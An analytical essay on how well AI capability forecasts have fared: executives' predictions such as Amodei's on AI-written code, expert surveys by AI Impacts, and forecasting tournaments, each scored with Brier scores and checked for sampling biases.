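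The number comes from Anthropic, which profits if customers believe it, and the essay cites no outside check. It still deserves more trust than Amodei's remark to Benioff, because it has a stated definition, was published in writing, and is lower than the 90% or more that the company's leaders had claimed in public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of his code. That figure is higher but rests on narrower evidence, since it describes one enthusiast who runs the product and doesn't show the company's average.

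Amodei was right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. Greenblatt puts Amodei's central estimate at about four and a half months. Fourteen months after the talk, Anthropic could still document only "more than 80%". If that figure is close to the truth, the change took at least three times as long as Amodei expected. Greenblatt's own guess in October 2025 was nine to fifteen months, which may also have been slightly too short.

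Commentators who agree on these facts still judge the claim differently. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post written a year after the talk, concluded that Amodei was wrong mainly in being "too facile", though the blogger had expected to laugh at the prediction. jessicata calls the claim false "in the relevant sense" because the number of lines is not a relevant measure. A commenter replied that it is a natural measure of how much code there is, which seems fair for a claim about a percentage of code.

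But lines of code are a poor measure of how much useful work AI does. Greenblatt guessed that even with AI writing 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic has reported larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with the company's newest model as with no AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. It also reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

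### Goals that companies grade themselves

OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 turned out better, but the evidence is weaker. When Altman announced the goal in October 2025, he gave no test for whether the company had met it. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

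A human intern also needs help, so needing help doesn't refute OpenAI's claim. But OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements, so it was unlikely to fail in public unless it wanted to. The result is reasonable evidence that its systems improved a lot in a year. Passing a test that someone else had fixed in advance would be better evidence that OpenAI can predict when a capability will arrive.

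In 2025, Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own work on coding agents. His forecast has a similar problem, because only Meta has the data to show whether it came true.

### Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027"

In December 2026 Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI is unmet but still open. Only the version on its website can fail, because the submission to the US government said "could". To make it testable, Greenblatt wrote Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). He would call the prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of three things:

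- carry out AI research with virtually no human help;
- do virtually all the remote research work of any given company, in most scientific fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6%. Anthropic had not stated a probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%. On that assumption, Anthropic's Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time, while Greenblatt's will be 0.0036 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does. Greenblatt warns against concluding much from one failed prediction.

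Waiting until July 2027 would leave little time to prepare if Anthropic were right. Greenblatt therefore compressed the schedule of the scenario *AI 2027* to end with powerful AI in March 2027, which gave him earlier milestones to check. On this schedule, AI would complete most day-long engineering tasks by March 2026, most two-week tasks by June, and most tasks that take many months by September. By December it would have taken over research engineering altogether. Greenblatt set these milestones himself because he could find none from Anthropic.

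AI roughly kept up with this schedule until spring. The evaluator METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. Greenblatt halves METR's figures because real work inside an AI company is harder, which gives at least eight hours, or about a working day. By June, AI had fallen behind Greenblatt's schedule, under which it should already have been completing most two-week tasks. Anthropic wrote that month that tasks taking a skilled person days could come into range later in 2026, and tasks taking weeks in 2027.

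Anthropic's essay also describes "large performance gaps" in choosing which goals to pursue. At the end of November, Amodei acknowledged that AI could not yet build its own successor, so the December milestone looks out of reach as well. By the company's own account, progress is at least six months behind what its prediction seemed to require. A sudden jump in progress could still make the prediction come true, but Greenblatt's 6% estimate now looks, if anything, too high.

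Greenblatt had worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit a mistake and would not revise its forecast during 2026. Amodei did move the date in his June essay, to between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but did not call this a revision. In October his co-founder Jack Clark said that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. Clark meant that AI had begun to speed up the research that leads to better AI, which is a much lower bar than Nobel-level ability in most fields.

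Other executives have gone further. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* noted in December that many had suggested AGI was already here, though its writer thought this might be premature. A company can claim that its prediction came true by loosening the criteria, but Anthropic put its four properties in writing in March 2025, so its prediction should be judged against those.

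Amodei made a more useful forecast in the same month. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and able to do any remote work, would arrive in two, three or "maybe four years". That gives a deadline of March 2029 and a probability that can be scored. At 75%, his Brier score will be about 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong. The forecast also suggests that the window on Anthropic's website was the early end of its chief executive's own range.

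### Leaders and critics who expected too little

The errors run in both directions. Anthropic planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth in a year, but Amodei said the company grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. An annualised rate assumes that the quarter's growth continues for four quarters, so 80-fold means roughly tripling in three months (3⁴ = 81), compared with the rise of about 78% implied by the plan.

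The surprise is smaller over longer periods. According to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026), revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, a pace that would multiply it by only about 4.4 over a year. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion. If the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, or 11 times as high. The plan for tenfold growth was badly wrong in the spring but looks nearly right for the whole year. Amodei used the plan to decide how many computers to buy and deliberately based it on the lower end of his expectations, so beating it doesn't show that he underestimated AI.

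Greenblatt underestimated the pace of near-term progress. In November 2025 he extended METR's trend and projected that AI would manage 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached that level by June at the latest. He was probably still right that Anthropic expected the final step too soon.

Taylor made the same kind of error in 2023. She expected that in 2025 AI would still fail at a task that people find easy and that resembles a puzzle she had, which asks for a sequence of 20 words with certain repetitions. She later marked her prediction wrong because she had underestimated language models.

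### Scoring the sceptics

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, predicted at the start of 2025 that by the year's end no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He was comfortably right. The blogger jessicata thought that AI could perhaps pass one task, on reading comprehension, and a commenter thought that the latest Claude model could probably pass another, which requires 10,000 lines of bug-free code.

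However, Marcus had the easier side of the question. Most things that AI can't do in January it still can't do in December, so someone who always predicts "not this year" will be right most of the time without knowing anything about AI. A fairer comparison would have Marcus and Amodei give probabilities on the same questions. Scoring those probabilities would heavily penalise a sceptic who gave a 1% chance to something that then happened.

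The sceptics' boldest claims usually lack a date. Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, has argued for years that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Marcus's claim has no deadline or agreed threshold, and LeCun's can only be proved wrong. LeCun's claim at Davos is easier to test because it has a deadline of January 2030. Someone will still have to decide when a language model stops being the central part of a system that also has memory, tools and other components.

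Sceptics have also made wrong predictions. Keenable lists two as too pessimistic, one by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus about computer chess in the 1960s and one by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that the era of deep learning would end by 2020. The Brooks example is questionable because his exact words matter, as Amodei's do. In predictions published in January 2018, Brooks gave 2020 as the date when the popular press would *start running stories* that the era was over, which could happen while deep learning thrived.

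### Why a list of misses has no hit rate

All 44 statements in Keenable's list are misses because its compilers included only misses. If the 30 people on it made 88 dated predictions in total, half came true; if they made 440, nine in ten did. The list would look the same either way, so it can't show whether AI leaders are usually wrong.

The collection is better evidence of the direction of errors, but it is still biased. Of the 44 misses, 42 expected too much too soon. People who expect AI to arrive quickly are more likely to give near dates, which are more likely to have passed by 2026. Someone who predicted in 2015 that AI would not write useful software before 2050 would have been wrong in the opposite direction, but few people write down such predictions and fewer collect them. Repetition also distorts the count, because six of the misses are Musk's and some statements revise earlier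 ones.

jessicata's collection is less biased because it includes hits, and because Taylor had collected some of the predictions before anyone knew the outcome. It covers eleven predictions about 2025. By her scoring one was correct (Marcus's), one was partly correct, and nine were false or mostly false, of which eight expected too much. She warns of a selection effect here too, since people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive. Only one of the eleven came with a probability. Aidan McLau gave 60% to an OpenAI model solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025. None did, for a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 baseline.

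Of the eleven predictions, one (9%) came true. They are not a random sample, and even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from almost zero to about 41%. The 9% rate applies at most to bold, public predictions about the next year or two, not to hedged forecasts such as Hassabis's 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

The record is a poor basis for estimating how much to stretch a leader's dates, because the full delay can be measured only for predictions that eventually come true. Amodei's 90% took at least three times as long as he expected. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 39 years later, about four times as long as they had allowed. Simon's other prediction, that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, is still unfulfilled after three times as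 long as he allowed, so its full delay is unknown.

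## Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known predictions about AI come from people who chose to make them, and those people tend to expect a lot of AI. A survey can reduce this bias by asking everyone in a defined group the same question, including people who would never predict publicly. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The combined forecast in the 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2042.

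That year comes out of a calculation with several steps, and it's possible that few respondents named it or anything near it.

### How AI Impacts arrives at a date

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that since 2023 her team has written to every researcher who had published in any of five leading conferences or a leading journal and whose contact details it could find. The earlier surveys covered only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that it wouldn't especially attract people who worry about AI. The team also sends many reminders and pays respondents about $50 each to get answers from people who have no strong interest in the subject.

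Most people invited to take part still don't reply. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that for the latest survey the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. AI Impacts argues that this rate is normal, since surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically get about 10%, and another recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. But a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample, and when about 90% of people don't answer, the result depends heavily on whether their views are similar to those of the people who do.

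The team then randomly assigns each respondent one target, either HLMI or full automation of labour, and one question format. In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities format, respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the target. In what it calls the fixed-years format, they give the chance of reaching it within set numbers of years, such as 10 or 20.

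Either way, each person supplies three points, but the team needs a probability for every year, so it fits a gamma curve to each person's answers. Statisticians often use gamma curves to model waiting times. The curve starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers control its shape and how far it stretches over time.

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points exactly. For example, the median answers about full automation in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. A gamma curve that matches the 50% and 90% answers puts the 10% point at about 41 years, nine years too early. The curve also can't represent a chance that HLMI never arrives, because it always approaches 100% eventually. If someone thinks there is a real chance of that, their fitted curve shows HLMI arriving very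 late instead.

Finally, the team averages the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's date. Suppose three people put the 50% point at 10, 20 and 200 years, and each thinks the event is equally likely in any year until it happens. The middle answer is 20 years, but the average curve reaches 50% after about 25 years.

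These choices are defensible, but so are others. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that Tom Adamczewski has reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts and released his code, so anyone can check how much the method matters. Any single date also hides how much researchers disagree. *2022 AI expert survey results* plots individual respondents' curves, and for almost any combination of year and probability, at least one respondent gave roughly that answer.

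### The dates so far

The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reaches 50%. Its figures come from Grace and colleagues, Portfolio, and the blogger Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
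| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The largest drop, 13 years, came between the second and third surveys. The second survey closed on 3 August 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which probably changed researchers' minds.

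However, some of the shift could come from a change in who answered. Alexander notes that only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, and in 2023 the team began inviting authors from four more venues. The fall from 2047 to 2042 is better evidence that opinion moved, because the team drew both samples from the same six venues, though the response rate dropped by a third.

The newest figure is also old. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. The publication date could easily lead readers to think that the answers took into account the progress made between the two dates.

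A more recent survey provides much weaker evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, reports on an online survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews conducted in early October 2026. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. This is much easier to achieve than HLMI, which requires doing *every* task better and more cheaply. The answers therefore don't show that HLMI is near, though they suggest that a survey of researchers today would give earlier dates than the one from 2024. But even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 22.3% would be about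 eight percentage points.

### Do the respondents have a date in mind?

In 2023 the two questions produced dates 69 years apart. AI Impacts had assigned people to the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and the samples were too large for chance to explain such a gap. The wording and setting of the questions must have caused it.

thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked what the two answers would mean if both were right. For about two generations, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, AI research included, and yet some occupation would remain that nobody could build a machine to do. Hardly anyone can believe that. No respondent had to notice the problem, though, because none of them answered both questions.

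Alexander thinks most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. He compares the result to a 2010 poll in which more people supported "gays" serving in the military than "homosexuals". People with firm views would have given the same answer to either wording, but people without them reacted to the word. Many of the AI researchers had spent their careers on things like computer vision or robot arms, and may never have tried to estimate when human labour would end before taking the survey.

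The difference between asking for years and asking for probabilities supports him. In 2016, the median respondent asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent asked for a probability at 40 years said 30%. Respondents asked for a year gave AI an even chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years, but those asked for a probability at ten years put it at 27.5%. But when Patrick Levermore (2023) checked ten tasks, asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for only five, the same for three and earlier for two.

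Round numbers are another sign of guesswork. The 2016 survey asked about 32 narrower tasks, and the median date for 15 of them was exactly ten years away. When the 2022 survey asked about the same 32 tasks, the median date for 16 of them was exactly five years away. Researchers who had worked out separate forecasts for transcribing speech, assembling Lego and running a five-kilometre race would be unlikely to get the same number for all three.

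But the answers do contain some information. In all four surveys, the date for full automation was at least 56 years later than the date for HLMI, so researchers respond to each question consistently. Both dates also moved earlier after 2022, HLMI by 17 years and full automation by 66. Many researchers seem to sense that AI is progressing faster than they expected, without having a particular year in mind. If so, a change between two surveys that used the same wording is more informative than the date in either one. This doesn't settle whether a forecaster should assume that the next survey will move the same way.

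Researchers' forecast for human-level AI is 2042 or 2098 depending on the question, so quoting only one of these years favors either the earlier or the later answer. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She still prefers them to the unstated guesses that policymakers would otherwise rely on.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

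Nobody can score the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence yet, but the forecasts for 32 narrower tasks give some evidence of how well the respondents predict AI progress. The tasks range from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker, and the 2016 respondents expected AI to be able to do many of them within a decade.

Levermore scored these forecasts in early 2023. He took the median years that experts gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each task being feasible, and judged whether AI had publicly achieved the task by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" meant that a top laboratory could do the task in under a year, he allowed a year for the work and used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

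He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and the experts had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 baseline. He calculated that they would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26 or 0.27; his post gives both) or to be achieved 1.5 times sooner (0.29). He concluded that they had been "pretty accurate" and that readers should trust their other forecasts slightly more.

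Levermore's method made the experts look somewhat worse than they were. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability they had stated. For example, they gave a 10% chance that AI would write simple Python code within three years and 50% within ten. A straight line between those points gives about 24% at five and a half years, but he counted it as 10%. AI did learn to write Python, so the experts' penalty was (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, when it might have been about 0.57. Six tasks of this kind account for roughly 70% of their total penalty.

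However, 0.25 is an easy score to beat here, because most of the tasks had not happened. Someone who gave every task a 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts. So the experts were mainly right about the overall pace of progress, and were less good at predicting which tasks AI would achieve. AI had achieved four of the eight tasks to which they gave at least an even chance, and six of the other 24.

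The experts had some idea of which tasks were easier, but Levermore's test overstates how much they knew. He shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks, which worsened the score to 0.31. But he did this only once, and the average over all possible shuffles of the rounded forecasts he used would be about 0.27.

Levermore also cautioned that companies might have achieved tasks without announcing them, and that his verdicts were partly subjective. He was 90% confident that the true number of achieved tasks was between 7 and 15. He doubted that success over five years is much evidence for the reliability of forecasts over forty.

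The tasks aren't independent either. By Alexander's account, ChatGPT achieved five of them when it came out in November 2022. If OpenAI had released it after February 2023, Levermore would presumably have counted five achieved tasks instead of ten. The experts would then have looked far too optimistic about how many tasks AI would achieve, but their Brier score would have improved to about 0.14, because the rounding had lowered so many of their forecasts to 10%. A score of 0.21 is weak evidence of skill when the release date of one product can change it that much.

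### The same survey six years later

Alexander was at first even more impressed by the 2016 survey than Levermore was. By his count, the experts had been too early on six tasks and too late on six, and AI had failed to meet the date they were 90% sure of on only one task, the video game *Angry Birds*. He changed his mind after looking at the 2022 survey, which asked about the same tasks in the same words.

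By early 2023, AI had achieved nine of the tasks, all earlier than the experts surveyed in 2022 had expected. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had already achieved several of them before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the experts expected AI to reach that level in 2027. They also expected AI to start sorting images into new categories and writing simple Python in 2025, though it had done both in 2021.

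Perhaps respondents assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about things that had already happened. Alexander tested this explanation with the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. The assumption couldn't have misled respondents about these tasks, yet their median forecasts were still between four and ten years. The experts again expected *Angry Birds* to be the first task achieved, and Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between their expected order and the actual one.

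The count of nine tasks achieved earlier than forecast and none later is weaker evidence against the experts than it seems. Alexander was writing less than a year after the survey, and the earliest median date for any task was 2024, so no task could yet have been late. He also grades two tasks inconsistently, marking them as achieved when he scores the 2016 survey but as unachieved when he scores the 2022 one. The misdated tasks are a more serious problem, because experts who don't know what AI in their own field can already do are poorly placed to predict what it will do next.

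Alexander suspects that people give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whenever they are asked. He mentions Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, who noticed that forecasts of transformative AI tend to land about 30 years after they are made. Researchers who always said that a moderately hard task was six years away would look very accurate in one survey and badly wrong in the next. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median task moved three years later. A group with fixed beliefs and no new information would have kept the same dates, and a group that only repeated the same number of years would have moved them six years later, so the researchers were halfway between.

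The 2022 survey greatly weakens the evidence from 2016 that researchers forecast AI progress well. Similar people answering the same questions did well in 2016 but badly in 2022, which is roughly what one would expect if the first result owed a lot to luck. The 2022 researchers expected too little from AI, while the usual complaint is that AI predictions expect too much. We therefore can't assume that researchers' dates are too early just because earlier enthusiasts' dates were. The 2016 survey also asked for the chance that AI could do each task within ten years. Those forecasts fell due in 2026, so a better test is now possible.

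### Ninety-five older predictions

Before AI Impacts began its surveys, the main evidence on expert forecasts of AI was a collection of public statements going back to the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of these statements that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each prediction to a single year and compared how many years away different kinds of people had expected human-level AI to be.

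The most common predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The experts' predictions contradicted each other, and as a group they looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise in AI adds little to a forecast of its arrival. This seems plausible, because experts forecast well when they make many predictions and soon learn which were wrong, and nobody has had that kind of feedback about human-level AI.

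The collection, like other lists of public predictions, leaves out most people who think AI is centuries away, because they rarely write articles about it. This alone could produce a cluster of predictions 15 to 25 years out, which is soon enough to interest an audience.

Reducing each statement to one year also loses a lot of information, because "not before 2030", "by 2030" and "probably around 2030" are different claims. When AI Impacts corrected and re-examined the data, it recorded separately the latest year in which a speaker still thought AI unlikely and the earliest in which they thought it likely. It also found that people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, so finding no difference between experts and everyone else may be partly a result of grouping the experts too broadly. Some of the groups are also very small when 95 statements are divided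 by profession and decade, so a failure to find a difference is not good evidence that there is none.

The surveys don't fit well with the idea that researchers always place human-level AI about twenty years away. The predicted wait for HLMI would then have stayed level, but it fell from 45 years to 37, then 24, then 18. However, the latest figure lies within Armstrong and Sotala's range, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on it.

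### Who becomes an AI researcher, and who replies

People who expect AI to succeed are more likely to study it than people who expect it to stall. Sarma and colleagues, citing AI Impacts, list this selection bias among the limitations of expert surveys. The bias is stronger among the founders of AI companies, most of whom believed in rapid progress before they founded them.

AI Impacts tried to estimate the size of this effect by comparing groups. Selection for optimism should be strongest among AGI specialists, weaker among other AI researchers and weakest among outsiders, so the differences between their forecasts indicate its size. AI Impacts judged the bias to be on the scale of decades. This estimate is rough and could be too high for two reasons. Part of the difference may come from specialists knowing something that others don't, and the comparison relied largely on the same flawed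 collection of public statements.

The bias may be smaller among the people AI Impacts surveys. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Most apparently came to AI to publish papers on machine learning, not because they were preoccupied with machines that surpass people. Researchers can publish such papers even if they don't expect HLMI until 2150.

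Other biases push the surveys' forecasts later. AI Impacts found that in 2023 people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person, and that those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. Portfolio reports that the latest survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues the team samples from. If their staff agree with their chief executives, including more of them would make the forecast earlier.

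Nobody knows how these biases add up. But asking the same researchers about occupations instead of tasks moves their forecast from 2042 to 2098, which is more than a twenty-year correction for optimism would move it.

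## Superforecasters, expert panels and forecasting platforms

AI Impacts selected researchers for its surveys because they had published papers, and paid them the same whether they forecast well or badly. Most had never found out how accurate their earlier guesses were. Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and online platforms change some of these conditions to try to get better forecasts.

### How forecasters qualify and what they earn

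*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as competitions that reveal who gives more accurate probabilities, and on which topics. IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, sponsored the best-known tournament, on world politics, from 2011 to 2015. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of that tournament, and the rest by doing very well on a public site, Good Judgment Open. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate for several years, which makes luck a less likely explanation for their results.

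Many organisers also pay for accuracy, using rules like the Brier score that reward honest probabilities. Unlike a flat payment, this gives respondents a reason to think hard and to set aside what they would like to be true. But organisers can't pay for accuracy until they know the outcome, so nobody can win a prize this decade for a good forecast about 2050.

Some tournaments let forecasters read each other's arguments and revise their answers. The organiser then usually reports the median, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. But if everyone overlooks the same development, the median will miss it too.

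### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used all of these methods. It ran from June to October 2022 and ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war, climate and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a series of forum posts, instead gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

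According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the groups, and members discussed their forecasts again before giving new ones. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and rewarded explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

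*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-term threats from AI. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's mind much.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes, and the institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows how likely each group had thought four results that AI went on to achieve. The figures come from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

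| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups thought all four unlikely. Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives the superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

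Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four failures, so a forecaster who misjudged that one development would have got every row wrong. Still, the tournament result wasn't a fluke. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress in that experiment, though both studies included the MATH test.

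The participants made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate and less accurate on AI, apparently because they expected less technological change in both.

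Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

### Why two simple rules did so well

Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain. But the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

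The institute's explanation is that many questions were about things that change slowly or events that were unlikely to happen. For example, power stations take years to build, so construction already under way largely determines the share of a country's electricity that will come from wind and solar power next year. The trend rule will therefore be nearly right, and a forecaster who adds two percentage points after reading about an exciting new policy will usually do worse.

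Rare events favour the no-change rule even more. Suppose ten unrelated disasters each have a 2% chance of happening before the deadline. There is an 82% chance that none happens, in which case the rule, which gives each disaster a probability of zero, gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a forecaster who correctly gives each one 2% scores 0.0004. If one disaster does happen, the rule scores 0.1 and the forecaster about 0.096. So the rule would usually beat someone who knew the exact probabilities, because a short list of questions rarely includes a disaster that happened.

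The result is therefore a poor reason to assume that AI will stop improving. AI test scores were neither slow-moving nor rare events, and a rule that predicted they would stay at their 2022 level must have done very badly. The comparison with the trend rule is more worrying for anyone who relies on panels, because it suggests that months of expert discussion added little to what simply extending past trends would have given. But it covers all 38 questions together, so it doesn't show that the trend rule would have done better on the AI questions alone.

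### Forecasters who already expected rapid progress

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 forecasters on what would happen in 2025. It recruited them mainly through posts on X and its newsletter, and did not require a record of accurate forecasts. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, helped analyse the answers. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

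If enthusiasm distorts short-term forecasts, this group should have expected far too much.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
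| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters expected too much on one of the five tests, too little on two, and were very close on the other two. This is much better than the 2022 tournament's record on AI, but they only had to forecast one year ahead, and they already knew about ChatGPT.

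The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The median of all the forecasts combined was closer to the eventual score than either of these.

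The survey's forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Its starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 underestimated AI revenue in 2025.

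They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the medians a Brier score of 0.26, no better than forecasting 50% each time.

The forecasters judged their own uncertainty fairly well. For each numerical question, some gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 77% of these ranges did, compared with 36% for the finance chiefs who forecast the stock market. The ranges were worst on revenue, where 58% contained the answer. However, fewer than two-fifths of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. AI Digest has opened a 2026 edition, but nobody can fully score it until the year ends.

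### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

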